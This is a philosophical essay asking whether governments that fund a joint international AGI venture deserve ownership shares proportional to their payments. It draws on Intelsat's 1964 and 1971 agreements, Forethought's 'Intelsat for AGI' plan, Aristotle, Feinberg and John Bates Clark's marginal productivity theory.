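# Do States That Fund a Joint AI Project Deserve to Own It in Proportion to What They Pay?

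## Joint AI ventures and how their shares could be set

A joint AI venture is a project to develop advanced AI that several governments fund and oversee together. Its members might buy chips, build data centres, lend researchers and hire one or more companies to train the models. If the venture succeeds, its models, hardware and income may be worth a great deal, so its members need a way to decide how much each of them owns. One answer is that each state should own a share proportional to what it contributed, so a government that supplied 30% of the resources would own 30% of the venture.

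Governments could set ownership in proportion to payment simply because they can all agree to that rule. But the rule also has a moral version, which holds that states that pay more deserve to own more. In the philosophical sense, a person or state deserves something when they are worthy of it because of what they have done or are, whether or not any rule grants it. Defenders of the moral version will look for organisations in which members' shares have matched their payments. The obvious candidate is Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to build a worldwide network of communications satellites. It has become the model for the most concrete recent plan for a joint AI venture.

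### Why governments might build AI together

The plainest reason is cost. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, draws a comparison with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Particle accelerators outgrew the budgets of research groups, then of universities, then of small countries, and European governments pooled their money. Belfield estimated that the computing cluster for a leading training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of AI chips, five gigawatts of power and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, puts the largest run at $1 trillion by the end of the decade. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially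 all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.)

States could pool technology, researchers and electricity as well as money. The United States designs most of the leading chips, but it depends on the Dutch firm ASML for the machines that print them, on TSMC in Taiwan to make them, and on suppliers in Japan and South Korea. Britain and Canada have AI researchers. Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap, plentiful electricity. Belfield argues for an American-led project with allies partly because no single government controls all these resources.

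Putting several governments in charge also makes it harder for any one of them to use advanced AI to dominate the rest, and other countries may see a joint project as more legitimate than an American project alone. Belfield adds that rivals would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, since one leader could hardly persuade every ally and company to join a secret plan. Without a joint project, the smaller partners may have no say at all. But a joint project is likely to be slower and more bureaucratic, and each additional partner is another place from which a spy could steal the models. Forethought tentatively favours a joint project.

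These motives complicate the question of ownership. Some states would contribute cash, others would contribute things that cash cannot easily buy, and a few might win a share because of what they could withhold. Forethought lists a threat to stop supplying lithography machines or chips among the levers that allies have in negotiations with Washington. A country that gets 3% of a venture by making such a threat holds its share because of its bargaining power, even if it later pays 3% of the bills.

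### What a share gives its holder

A share in an ordinary company usually bundles several rights together. The members of a joint AI venture could allocate four such rights separately: a right to part of the profit, a right to vote on decisions, a right to use the models and computing power, and a claim on the assets if a member leaves or the venture closes. Residual ownership is the right to whatever profit and assets remain after the venture has paid its fixed claims. It covers the rights to profit and assets, but need not include a right to vote or to use the computing power.

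Real and proposed arrangements separate the rights that make up ownership. Under the Forethought plan, companies can buy equity and collect profit, but only countries vote. Members can buy the most advanced chips, while outsiders who follow the rules can pay for access to some of the models. Belfield expects an American-led project to give its partners weaker rights than votes. The US government would decide, and allies could object and, ultimately, leave.

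In the F-35 fighter programme, which Belfield also discusses, payment bought access. Lockheed Martin is the lead contractor, and allies including Britain, Canada and the Netherlands joined in three tiers. The tiers reflect how much each country paid, how much technology it received, which subcontracts its firms could bid for and how early it could have the aircraft. Paying gave a partner earlier access but not proportional ownership of the design, and the United States kept first access.

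For AI, the difference between profit and access could matter a good deal. A finance ministry might be content with a dividend, but a government worried about its defences or about falling behind in science would probably give up some of that dividend for guaranteed computing time. So the claim that a state "deserves 10%" is incomplete unless it specifies what the 10% is a share of.

### From contributions to percentages

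An ownership key is a rule that turns facts about states into percentage shares. The facts can be of almost any kind. One key might give every member the same share, another might follow population or national income, and a third might follow how much each member uses the product. The contribution key looks at a single fact, the member's contribution, and divides it by the sum of all contributions:

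s_i = c_i / Σc

Here c_i is what state i has put in, Σc is the total that all the states have put in, and s_i is state i's share.

Suppose that three states contribute only cash. State A pays $60 billion, State B pays $30 billion and State C pays $10 billion, so their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The project then needs more money, and only B is willing to supply it. B pays another $30 billion, which raises the total to $130 billion. A and B now hold 46.2% each, and C holds 7.7%. A has lost its majority and C has lost almost a quarter of its stake, though neither has withdrawn any money. To return to 60%, A would have to add $45 billion.

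Under this key, a member's share depends on what every other member pays, and any member can raise its share by paying more for as long as the venture accepts the money. Every contribution must also be measured in the same unit. This is easy for cash, at least if a dollar in the first year counts the same as a dollar in the fifth. Chips, buildings and staff must first be given a price, and projects such as the fusion reactor ITER and the European supercomputing partnership EuroHPC have had to write rules for setting one. The key does not determine which of the four rights it governs. A treaty could use it to divide profit but give each member one vote.

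### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's January 2026 plan gives specific percentages. The founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Taiwan matters more to that supply than any of these countries, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will join later.

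| Holder | Equity | Reason | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Political feasibility, given American dominance in AI | Invests in proportion to its equity |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Founding status, from intelligence ties or a place in the chip supply chain | Invest in proportion to their equity |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | A reward for staying out of frontier training | None |
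| Other states, companies and individuals | 23% | Money for successive training runs | Buy their equity in stages |

The argument for the American figure is that the United States dominates the field and would most likely still dominate it without an international project, so it would refuse terms that left it without a majority. This argument does not depend on what the United States has paid or will pay. Votes are allocated by equity, though the largest decisions need wider support.

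Countries are in "good standing" if they agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Half of their 10% is divided equally among them and half by population. This share is meant to give outsiders a reason not to steal the models or race to build their own, though Forethought also calls the sharing fairer. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages, because the venture would have to finance one training run after another.

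Members may contribute money, services or products, and they receive profit in proportion to their investment. This rule is slightly at odds with the reserved 10%, whose holders receive a share of the profits without investing. The two are consistent if the paying members divide the other 90% among themselves. If they also all pay the same price for each percentage point, the United States would supply about 58% of the money (52/90) and own 52% of the equity. Before any outside sales, it would supply nearly 78% of the founders' capital. The paying members would deliberately subsidise the non-paying ones, and to that extent even the plan's results would differ from those of a contribution key.

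Forethought describes the scheme as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The order of the steps matters more here than the exact numbers. The plan first sets the founders' shares, based on a judgement about politics, and each founder then invests to match its share.

### Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

The satellite organisation began as Cold War strategy. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites, and President Kennedy announced a global system in May 1961. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with some public control. Two years later the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to own the system jointly, with COMSAT as manager. The system's first satellite went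 up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered the globe, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The United States did not need its partners' money to build Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), COMSAT raised $200 million in its first public share sale, and investors wanted more shares than it had to sell. The interim agreement estimated that designing and building the whole system would cost the same amount. The United States wanted other countries to participate because imposing the system on them would have spoiled the propaganda victory, and because foreign governments had to permit the ground stations in any case.

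The members set their shares by estimating how much each country would use the system, based on international telephone traffic. The United States made more international calls than any other country. Its share rose further because the count also included domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which included traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

Forethought gives the resulting American share as 60.1%, but the treaty's annex, printed in full in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 61.0%. The annex is almost certainly right, because the listed quotas add up to 100% only with 61.0%. The rules on new members also support this figure. Later joiners could take at most 17% between them, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion, so a 61.0% share could fall no lower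 than 50.6%. That fits the permanent American majority of at least 50.5% that Forethought itself reports, whereas a 60.1% share could have fallen below half. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and the Vatican 0.05%.

Each member cast votes equal to its quota. On a list of important matters, the United States also needed the support of others holding at least 12.5%, so it had to win over some Europeans. If the members were still deadlocked after sixty days, the requirement for certain decisions fell to 8.5%, which was exactly the combined quota of Canada, Australia and Japan.

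The Americans got quick terms that suited them in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent arrangements took effect in February 1973, under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) and a companion Operating Agreement. They based shares on measured use instead of estimates. On 1 March each year, Intelsat calculated each member's percentage of total use from the charges due over the previous six months, and this percentage became the member's investment share. No member's share could fall below 0.05%.

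Members then settled up in cash. If the organisation's net assets were $300 million and one member's part of the traffic rose from 4% to 6% in a year, that member would owe 2% of the valuation, or $6 million, to members whose shares had fallen. These figures are invented, but the procedure is from the Operating Agreement.

The permanent agreements also pulled the four rights further apart than the interim ones had:

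- Profit took the form of repayment of capital plus a return on it. The governors had to keep the rate as close as they could to the cost of money on world markets, with an allowance for risk.
- No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, however large the investment share behind them, and any excess went in equal parts to the other governors. In the assembly of member states each country had one vote.
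- Access did not depend on investment. All users paid the same rate for the same type of service.
- A member that left could claim its percentage of the organisation's net value, less what it owed. The satellites themselves now belonged to Intelsat, whereas under the interim agreement the members had owned them directly, in undivided shares.

A heavy user could hold half the investment but only 40% of the board's votes, and a state with hardly any investment could use the satellites on the same terms.

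Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted for more than a decade. Domestic and regional satellite systems then began to compete with it, and in the 1990s fibre-optic cables took the telephone traffic between fixed points. Competition forced prices down in rich countries, and because Intelsat could not charge different customers different prices, poor countries got the lower prices as well. The rich members lost interest in paying for poor countries' lower prices. The end of the Cold War had also removed the original American motive for supporting Intelsat, and in 2001 the members privatised it.

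### Payment that earns a share, and a share that sets a payment

Under Article III of the interim agreement, the members owned the system "in proportion to their respective contributions" to its costs. Read alone, that wording makes the agreement look like a perfect precedent for the contribution key, as if some twenty governments had accepted in 1964 that a state should own what it pays for.

Under Article VI, however, the shares determined the payments. Each member had to pay "its quota" of the costs, and the annex already listed the quotas next to the members' names. Out of a planned $200 million, the United States therefore had to pay $122 million, Britain $16.8 million and the Vatican $100,000.

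The algebra shows why it is so easy to confuse the two. Write C for the total cost and u_i for a member's estimated use. Intelsat took two steps:

s_i = u_i / Σu, and then c_i = s_i × C

Dividing the second equation by C gives s_i = c_i / C, which is the contribution key. No one could tell from the final payments and shares alone which rule produced them.

A contribution key and the Intelsat treaty give different results when a member pays more or less than planned. If Britain had offered $40 million in 1964 while the others paid as planned, a contribution key would have raised its share from 8.4% to about 18%. Under the treaty its share would have stayed at 8.4%, because the treaty set both its share and its portion of the cost at that figure. A member that paid half as much would get a smaller share under a contribution key, whereas Intelsat treated underpayment the way organisations treat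 unpaid dues. A member that fell behind owed interest at 6%. After three months it lost the use of all its rights, and the other members could then treat it as having withdrawn.

Under the 1973 arrangements, too, a member's share determined what it paid. At the annual settlement, a member whose use had risen received a larger share and a bill for the increase. Founders in the Forethought plan would be in a similar position, except that politics would set their shares instead of telephone traffic. If South Korea wanted to put in twice its assigned amount, the plan has no rule that would give it twice the equity, and the 23% on sale is for non-founders.

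This weakens both cases as support for the claim that states deserve ownership in proportion to what they pay, because that claim needs payment to be the reason for the share. In Intelsat the reason was use, and payment was an obligation that came with it. If the arrangement expressed any moral idea, it was probably that those who benefit most from a shared facility should pay the most for it. That is a reasonable way to divide costs, but it does not show that a state deserves to own the result because it paid.

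A defender of the desert claim can answer that the order of events does not matter, because each member did pay and perhaps deserved its share for doing so, whatever procedure had decided how much it was allowed to pay. This may explain why a paying member deserved something back, and why it would have been wrong to take the satellites away from it. But the claim is that members deserved shares in proportion to what they paid, and the negotiators set those proportions on grounds other than merit. Part of the American 61% came from telephone calls to Honolulu. If the negotiators had left those calls out, the United States would have had a smaller share and a smaller bill, but no member would have been more or less deserving.

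The same documents contain some better precedents on a smaller scale. If Intelsat needed more than the first $200 million, no member had to contribute to the extra. Other members could take over any part that one declined, and the quotas were adjusted to match. A government that chose to pay more therefore owned more because it had paid. The 1971 rules kept some of this choice by letting a member whose share was about to rise with its traffic ask for a smaller one, so long as other members volunteered to take on the difference. But both provisions made only marginal changes to shares already set by telephone traffic.

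In the Forethought plan, payment is the main basis for allocating equity only for the 23% on sale. A state or company that buys 2% of the equity gets it because it has paid, and would get more by paying more. Like any purchaser, it buys through a contract at the price the venture has set. That contract gives the buyer an entitlement, a claim that comes from a valid rule, contract or transfer and holds whether or not the buyer deserves anything. Showing that the buyer also deserves the 2% takes a further argument, which would have to hold even without a contract.

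## The desert argument, premise by premise

Suppose a court ruled that the buyer's contract was void. If the buyer still ought to have its 2%, something about the buyer must explain why. The philosopher Joel Feinberg set out this requirement in his 1963 essay "Justice and Personal Desert", which later writers on desert still start from. In the passages quoted by Babcock, a former editor at Libertarianism.org, Feinberg holds that a person can deserve a treatment only because of "some possessed characteristic or prior activity".

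Desert is a relation with three parts. The formula in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* is "S deserves M in virtue of B". S is the subject, M is the treatment it deserves, and B is the desert basis, the fact about the subject that makes it worthy of M. For a joint AI venture, S is a state, M is a percentage of the venture, and B is the fact that the state supplied that percentage of the resources.

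Feinberg thought no single list of conditions could cover every case of desert, because what makes someone deserving depends on what they are said to deserve. A student deserves a high grade for good coursework and compensation for an injury, but not compensation for good coursework. So a defender of the contribution key has to show that payment is the right kind of basis for ownership in particular. A state that paid may well deserve something, but that could be thanks or its money back rather than a share of ownership.

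### One mina in a hundred

The claim dates back at least to the fourth century BC, when Aristotle described in *Politics* a partnership in which one partner puts in one mina (a hundred drachmas) and the other puts in ninety-nine. He wrote that it would be unjust for the two to share the principal or the profits equally.

Aristotle used the partnership to explain an argument that he rejected. Supporters of oligarchy wanted the rich to govern because they thought those who held most of a city's property should hold most of its power. Aristotle granted that they would be right if people had formed the city only for the sake of property. But he thought people had formed it to live well, so the largest share belonged to those who contributed most to that purpose, even if others were richer or better born. The oligarchs had assumed that being unequal to others in wealth made them unequal in everything.

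Aristotle thus kept the idea that shares should follow contributions. What counts as a contribution, for him, depends on what the association is for.

An AI venture looks at first like a commercial partnership. Aristotle argued that a city is more than an alliance or a trade pact. Otherwise the Etruscans and the Carthaginians, who had treaties with each other about imports and defence, would have been citizens of one state. They had no common magistrates to enforce those treaties, and neither people cared about the other's character. A treaty under which nine governments buy chips and sell access to models seems to be the same kind of agreement. Forethought also expects AGI to serve mainly commercial purposes, rather than military or scientific ones.

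But the stated aim of the "Intelsat for AGI" plan is to develop advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity" and to prevent destructive uses of it. According to Forethought, the members would vote on the basic values the models should follow and on whether to release them. They would also exclude from AI-related trade any country that kept training frontier models. The Etruscans and Carthaginians shared nothing like this. Such a venture would earn money for its investors and make rules for people who had never invested. The partner who put in ninety-nine minae has a good claim to most of the money, but his claim to make the rules is no better than the oligarchs' was.

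Aristotle allowed the rich some claim to office, because a city needs taxpayers and cannot consist entirely of poor men. But it needs justice and courage just as much. He also pointed out that if wealth alone decided who held office, one man richer than all the others combined ought to rule them.

### What the proportional formula leaves open

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* contains a general rule for dividing things. A just division involves at least two people and two things, and the ratio between the things must equal the ratio between the people. If a and b stand for the merits of the two people, and c and d for what each receives, then:

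a/b = c/d

In the next chapter of the *Ethics* Aristotle applies the rule to a common fund. What the participants take out must be in the same ratio as what they put in. Let payment stand for merit, and the contribution key almost follows. If one state has paid $60 billion and another $30 billion, the first must receive twice as much as the second. When this holds for every pair of states, each state's share is its payment multiplied by the same constant:

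s_i = k × c_i

The value of k depends on what the shares add up to. If the paying states own the whole venture, the shares add up to 1, so k is 1/Σc and the result is the contribution key. But the formula doesn't require them to own the whole. If the contribution key gives states A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10%, they could instead own 30%, 15% and 5%, with the other half going to countries that paid nothing, and the ratios between their shares would be the same. A defender of the contribution key therefore needs a separate reason why only contributors have any claim.

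The formula is also compatible with any measure of merit. Aristotle wrote that everyone agrees shares should follow merit of some kind, but that democrats measure it by free birth, oligarchs by wealth, and supporters of aristocracy by virtue. Dividing ownership by population satisfies a/b = c/d just as well as dividing it by payment. Each government negotiating over a venture will probably favour the measure on which it does best, which fits Aristotle's view that most people are bad judges in their own case.

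### The argument in six steps

So proportion is only one part of the modern claim. The full argument has six premises, and each could fail for a different reason.

1. States can deserve things. This would be false if desert required feelings that no state has, or if only the individuals behind a payment could deserve anything for it.
2. Contributing to a joint product is a desert basis. A counterexample would be a contributor who deserves nothing for what it supplied, such as a government that supplied stolen chips.
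3. Payment measures contribution. This fails if two states can pay the same amount and make very different differences to the result.
4. The fitting reward for contributing is ownership. This fails if repayment with a return, or early access to the models, would give a contributor everything it deserves.
5. The reward should be proportional to the contribution. Prizes are a warning here, because a runner who wins by a minute deserves the same medal as one who wins by a second.
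6. No stronger claim overrides what the contributors deserve. Such a claim might come from an earlier promise, from the needs of poorer countries, or from people whom the venture puts in danger.

If all six are true, each state deserves to own a share of the venture in proportion to what it paid.

The third premise is harder to check than it looks. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Michael Boylan, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person is given a jigsaw puzzle that is already 80% complete and finishes it, while another starts from nothing and completes 80%. By a common standard, the first person gets the credit for completing a puzzle, though the second did four times as much work. Similarly, a state that pays for the last, successful training run might get the credit even though others paid for the earlier runs that made it possible.

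Feinberg would probably have objected to the fourth premise. In an appendix on income, which Babcock quotes at length, he argued that people can deserve their incomes only as compensation for burdens, not as prizes or rewards. Refuse collectors, for example, deserve extra pay because their work is unpleasant. The compensation should be just enough to bring people to the level of everyone else, so if desert were all that mattered, everyone would end up equally well off. On this view, a state that put $30 billion into an AI venture would deserve enough to make up for going without the money and for the risk of losing it. That sum would not grow if the venture turned out to be worth trillions. But Feinberg was writing about wages, and a defender of the premise can reply that a funder helps to make the product as well as bearing a burden.

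He also gave a reason to treat the sixth premise with care, because he wrote that desert is always a reason for giving someone a thing, "but not always a conclusive reason". If the fastest runner in a race falls and loses, she may have deserved to win, but the trophy still goes to whoever crossed the line first. Similarly, a treaty that gave every member an equal share could rightly settle ownership, even if one member deserved more.

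### Can a state deserve anything?

People often speak as if things other than persons could be deserving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of a beautiful ancient city that deserves to be preserved, and finds no conceptual barrier to such claims. But such claims don't always require the deserving thing to have done anything. When people say that the mountain K2 deserves its reputation for difficulty, they may mean only that the reputation is accurate. A state that claims 30% of a venture does so because of something it did, so it needs to be an agent, or close to one.

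Many philosophers think that states are agents. Pettit, in *The Conversable Responsible Corporation*, includes them with companies, churches and universities. On the usual account, an agent must have something like beliefs and goals, be able to act on them, and be reasonably consistent (Piovarchy 2023, *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*). A group can meet these conditions through procedures such as majority voting, and can even reach decisions that none of its members would have made.

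A cabinet of three ministers might agree to fund an AI venture only if it is affordable, technically sound and safe. One minister doubts that it is affordable, another that it is technically sound, and the third that it is safe. Each accepts the other two points but would refuse if deciding alone. If they vote on each point separately, each passes two to one, and the cabinet funds the venture. In one sense, then, the decision belongs to the cabinet but not to any of its ministers.

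A group needs more than agency to be open to credit or blame. Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose account Piovarchy summarises, add that its choice must matter morally and that it must be able to judge its options and control which one it takes. Volkswagen met these conditions when it broke emissions laws. A government that debates whether to join an AI venture, and could stay out, seems to meet them too. If people can fairly blame it for a bad decision, they can presumably credit it for a good one. Fleming (2017), in *Moral Agents and Legal Persons*, uses the term "agential theory" for the view that states are responsible because they are moral agents, much like human beings.

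Most of the objections concern punishment. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) uses the example of the International Monetary Fund, which even God could not send to hell. *Leviathan on Trial* describes critics who argue that states cannot commit crimes, because they have no intentions, and that nobody can punish them, because they cannot suffer. Thompson, to whom Piovarchy replies, argues that groups cannot care about people and so cannot really feel guilt. A state can deserve a dividend without feeling guilt, but the objection about suffering does cause trouble for the first premise, because anything that cannot suffer from a penalty cannot enjoy a reward either.

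Lovett and Riedener take this line of thought furthest in *Group agents and moral status*. They argue that organisations are not conscious, so nothing is good or bad for them in the way that matters morally, and strictly speaking nobody owes them anything. Yet people do seem to have debts to organisations. For example, a lawyer who grew up in an orphanage that is now short of money seems to owe it some help, even if everyone who looked after her has left. She could not settle the debt by sending flowers to the staff.

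They solve this by saying that the lawyer's debt is really to the orphanage's present members. People have an interest in taking part in groups that act successfully, and the lawyer can respect that interest only by helping the orphanage itself. Similarly, if Japan funded an AI venture, the venture's other members would seem to owe Japan, but they would really owe Japanese citizens and could repay them only by repaying Japan.

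This saves a modest version of the first premise, that a state can hold a deserved share on behalf of its people. It does less to establish how large that share should be. Lovett and Riedener explain promises and gratitude, and gratitude does not require giving back a fixed proportion. The lawyer, for example, should help the orphanage but does not owe it a tenth of everything she earns.

### Taxpayers, rulers and heirs

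If the claim really belongs to people, it matters which people. According to a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Rawls and others, people can deserve something only on a basis for which they are responsible. Taxpayers supply the money, but the law makes them pay, and many of them may have opposed the project. Ministers and legislators choose to join, but they spend mostly other people's money. Only the state as a whole both made the decision and bore the cost, which is probably the best reason for treating it as the contributor.

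The principle has exceptions. Diners who fall ill from a restaurant's spoiled food deserve compensation, though they are not responsible for being ill. Taxpayers could likewise deserve something for bearing a burden they did not choose. But their claim would be to compensation, and first of all against their own government.

If taxpayers instead deserve a return because they contributed, the argument seems to apply within each state as well as between states. The finance ministry would have to distribute its profits in proportion to the tax each person paid, so a billionaire would get far more than a nurse. Few governments that favour the contribution key between states would want to apply it at home. They could answer that citizens pool their taxes for common purposes, but then they would have to explain why the members of the venture are not doing the same.

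Unelected governments raise a different problem. Lovett and Riedener argue that ordinary citizens of an autocracy have no real part in its decisions, and often carry them out only because they must. During the Great Leap Forward, for instance, the Chinese state mobilised people to melt down their pots and pans in backyard furnaces to make steel. Officials do take part in the decisions, but their interest in doing so is illegitimate, because their rule violates the other citizens' right to govern themselves. On this view, nobody owes an autocratic state anything for its help.

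The Forethought plan would have to deal with such cases because China could buy equity later, even though the founders are all democracies. If China put in $50 billion, the other members surely could not keep its share of the profits with a clear conscience, since they would be enriching themselves with money that came from the Chinese people. The claim to those profits would then belong to the Chinese people, and their government could at best hold the proceeds in trust. This is a reason to make sure the money reaches Chinese citizens, but it doesn't show that their rulers deserve a say in how the venture is run.

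Time weakens the connection further. A child born in Seoul in 2040 will have done nothing to fund a venture that South Korea joined in 2027. A person can deserve something only on the basis of a fact about that person, so the child cannot deserve part of the South Korean share, though she may be entitled to it, as an heir is entitled to a fortune. Philosophers who write about punishing states face the reverse problem. Erskine (2010) warns in *Kicking Bodies and Damning Souls* that a penalty aimed at a state may harm citizens who did no wrong.

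One response is to credit the state alone. Schwenkenbecher (2011), in *How to Punish Collective Agents*, describes states' duties to combat poverty or climate change as collective duties that no individual holds. Credit might work the same way, so that South Korea deserved its share without any South Korean deserving part of it. This view is coherent, but it brings back the problem that a state cannot enjoy what it receives. Its citizens would enjoy the share instead, and because the total equity is fixed, their unearned benefit would leave less for others.

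Government borrowing can change who pays for a state's share. If South Korea funded its part with thirty-year bonds, a child born in 2040 would help to repay them, and the taxpayers of 2027 would have contributed rather little. Citizens can therefore acquire a claim after the project is funded, but establishing it requires tracing who repaid the debt. The contribution key records only one figure for each state, so it doesn't show which citizens paid.

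### Contracts, incentives and fair play

Some of the contribution key's appeal comes from reasons other than desert, the closest of which is entitlement. Feinberg's example, in Babcock's summary, was the American presidency. A candidate is eligible if she is a natural-born citizen of at least thirty-five, deserves the office if she is honest, able and has a good programme, and becomes entitled to it by winning a majority of the electoral votes. Many winners have not deserved the office, and a government may likewise be entitled to the equity it bought without deserving it.

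Conversely, a state might deserve a share without being entitled to one. Suppose Norway gave $5 billion to the project before any treaty existed, so that no rule entitled it to a share. If the project then made an enormous profit, many people would feel that Norway deserved some of it, but it is much less clear that they would choose exactly Norway's fraction of the total funding.

Desert normally depends on what someone has already done, whereas incentives are meant to influence what they will do. Members of a venture may offer equity because they need money and states will not pay without it. This is a sensible reason, but it can justify giving equal contributors unequal shares. Two states might each put in $10 billion, though one would have accepted a 2% share and the other held out for 6%. If the purpose of equity is to attract money at the lowest price, they should get 2% and 6%, but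 if they deserve equity for what they paid, they should get equal shares.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of why usefulness cannot be a desert basis. Punishing an innocent person might have good consequences, but it would be absurd to conclude that the person deserved it. Likewise, a state does not come to deserve a 6% share just because giving it that share would bring in money. Feinberg accepted that financial incentives could justify unequal incomes, perhaps by making even the smallest shares larger than equal shares would have been, but he did not think this made the incomes deserved.

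In the version of the fair play principle that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955, people who accept restrictions under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right that others who benefit from it accept them too. This explains why it is wrong for a country to enjoy the safety a venture provides while refusing to bear any of the cost, but not why a state that bore 60% of the cost should own 60% of the result.

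Fair play can also justify a share for states that pay nothing. The countries in good standing under the Forethought plan accept a real restriction, so they could fairly ask for their 10% in return. If ownership were strictly proportional to contributions, they would get nothing unless restraint counted as a contribution.

The 52% share that the same plan assigns to the United States can be justified without claiming that the country deserves it. The share would have helped persuade Washington to join, and the United States would be entitled to it once the founders signed the treaty. But if Chinese laboratories had overtaken the American ones a month before the signing, the case for an American majority would have been much weaker, even if the United States had offered the same amount of money. Rather than argue that the founders deserve their position, Forethought concedes that so small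 a group is unjust to most of the world's population, and accepts it because there may be no other feasible way to put AGI under meaningful international control.

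## What supplying money can earn: a return, ownership or votes

Shareholders own a company and elect its board even if they have never worked there. Their defenders usually argue that their capital helped to make the product, that they gave up other uses for their money, or that they took a risk and judged it well. Governments that fund an AI venture could make the same arguments. But a bank that lends to a company also supplies capital, gives up other uses for it and takes a risk, and it gets only a fixed sum in return. Showing that a funder deserves a reward is therefore not enough to show that it should be an owner.

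### Capital and the corn harvest

The American economist John Bates Clark gave the best-known argument that capital earns what it produces. In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), he held that free competition would give every "agent of production" the wealth it creates. Wages would tend to equal the part of the product that comes from labour, and interest the part that comes from capital. Clark thought this mattered greatly because workers who found that they produced a lot and received only part of it would have a right to rebel.

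Dividing up a joint product is hard. Schweickart (2002), in *After Capitalism*, explains Clark's method, which he rejects, with ten equally skilled workers who grow 100 bushels of corn on five acres. One worker alone would grow 12 bushels and two would grow 26, so the second worker's marginal product, the amount that worker adds to the total, is 14. As the field gets crowded, each new worker adds less, and the tenth adds only 6. Since the workers are interchangeable, losing any one of them would reduce the harvest by 6 bushels, so Clark's method credits each worker with 6 bushels and labour as a whole with 60. It treats the land the same way. If the fifth acre adds 8 bushels, the method credits the five acres with 40.

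The credits for labour and land then add up to the whole harvest. A theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler guarantees this in the idealised case where doubling every input exactly doubles the output. Write Y for total output, L and K for the amounts of labour and of land or capital, and m_L and m_K for their marginal products:

Y = (L × m_L) + (K × m_K), or here 100 = (10 × 6) + (5 × 8)

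Under Clark's theory, governments that supply cash should divide their part of the output in proportion to what they paid, because one dollar buys as many chips as another and so every dollar has the same marginal product. The theory also fixes the size of that part, which is the marginal product of a dollar multiplied by the number of dollars supplied. Suppose the members supply $100 billion, the venture earns $200 billion, and the last billion they supplied raised its earnings by $1.2 billion. The funders have then contributed $120 billion of the earnings. The other $80 billion is the product of the researchers and whatever else went into the models, so dividing all $200 billion among the funders would pay them for other people's work.

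Clark did leave some income for the entrepreneur, who takes whatever remains after the other claims. An essay in *Economic Essays in Honor of John Bates Clark* argues that this share does not fit Clark's own principle. The remainder need not match anything the entrepreneur added.

In *Spreading the Wealth Around* (2010), the Harvard economist N. Gregory Mankiw revives the moral side of the theory by proposing that people who contribute more to society deserve higher incomes. On this view, everyone would get what they deserve under ideal competition, because everyone would earn the value of their marginal product. His examples are Steven Spielberg, Steve Jobs, David Letterman and J. K. Rowling, whose millions few people resent. All four made something, and most people would probably feel less warmly about an investor who bought Apple shares and forgot about them. A government that funds an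 AI venture is somewhere between these creators and the passive investor.

Schweickart accepts the mathematics but rejects the moral conclusion. If the ten workers farmed the same field as a collective, they would keep all 100 bushels, and nobody would think they owed 40 of them to the land. The landlord gets the 40 only because, under the theory, the land's marginal product counts as his contribution. In the theory he only lets others use the field, without supervising, inventing or choosing anything, and Schweickart denies that "granting permission" is a productive activity. Bruenig, in *Desert and Capitalism Again*, quotes the economist Joan Robinson's similar point that even if capital is productive, "owning capital is not a productive activity". Income from capital can go to someone in a coma, to a dead person's estate or to a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment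 fund.

The objection is weaker against states that fund AI than against landlords. A landlord can let the same field again after the harvest, whereas the members of a venture spend their money on chips that soon go out of date. A government also does more than give permission, because it has to choose this project over others. Still, measuring what would be lost without an input doesn't show whether its supplier helped make the product or only allowed it to be made. If a watchman has the only key to a warehouse full of medicine, nothing can be delivered without him, yet he has made none of the medicine. Some of what a state with scarce chips can "add" to a venture may likewise come from allowing the work rather than doing it.

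Clark's theory also depends on competition, which an AI venture might not face. He described an economy in which the amounts of labour and capital stay fixed and methods of production have stopped improving. Forethought wants the international project to have at least a short-term monopoly on AGI. As Schweickart notes, economists of Clark's school accept that monopolists receive more than they contribute.

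Mankiw's version has the same problem. He defends competitive incomes partly because any group that felt poorly rewarded could leave and do better on its own, but members of the Forethought project would promise not to train frontier models outside it without permission. He also accepts that someone who makes money by harming bystanders gets more than they contributed and should pay a corrective tax. By that standard, the funders of a venture that endangered outsiders could claim to deserve only what remained after deducting the cost of that danger.

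Few economists have followed Clark this far. Fiorito and Vatiero document attacks on his ethical views from economists of virtually every school, including some close to his own. In *Greg Mankiw and the One Percent*, a reply to Mankiw, Solow observes that being born tall or good-looking can raise the market value of a person's marginal product without making them more deserving. *Just Deserts?*, another reply, emphasises differences in bargaining power, which would matter in any negotiation between the United States and a country the size of New Zealand.

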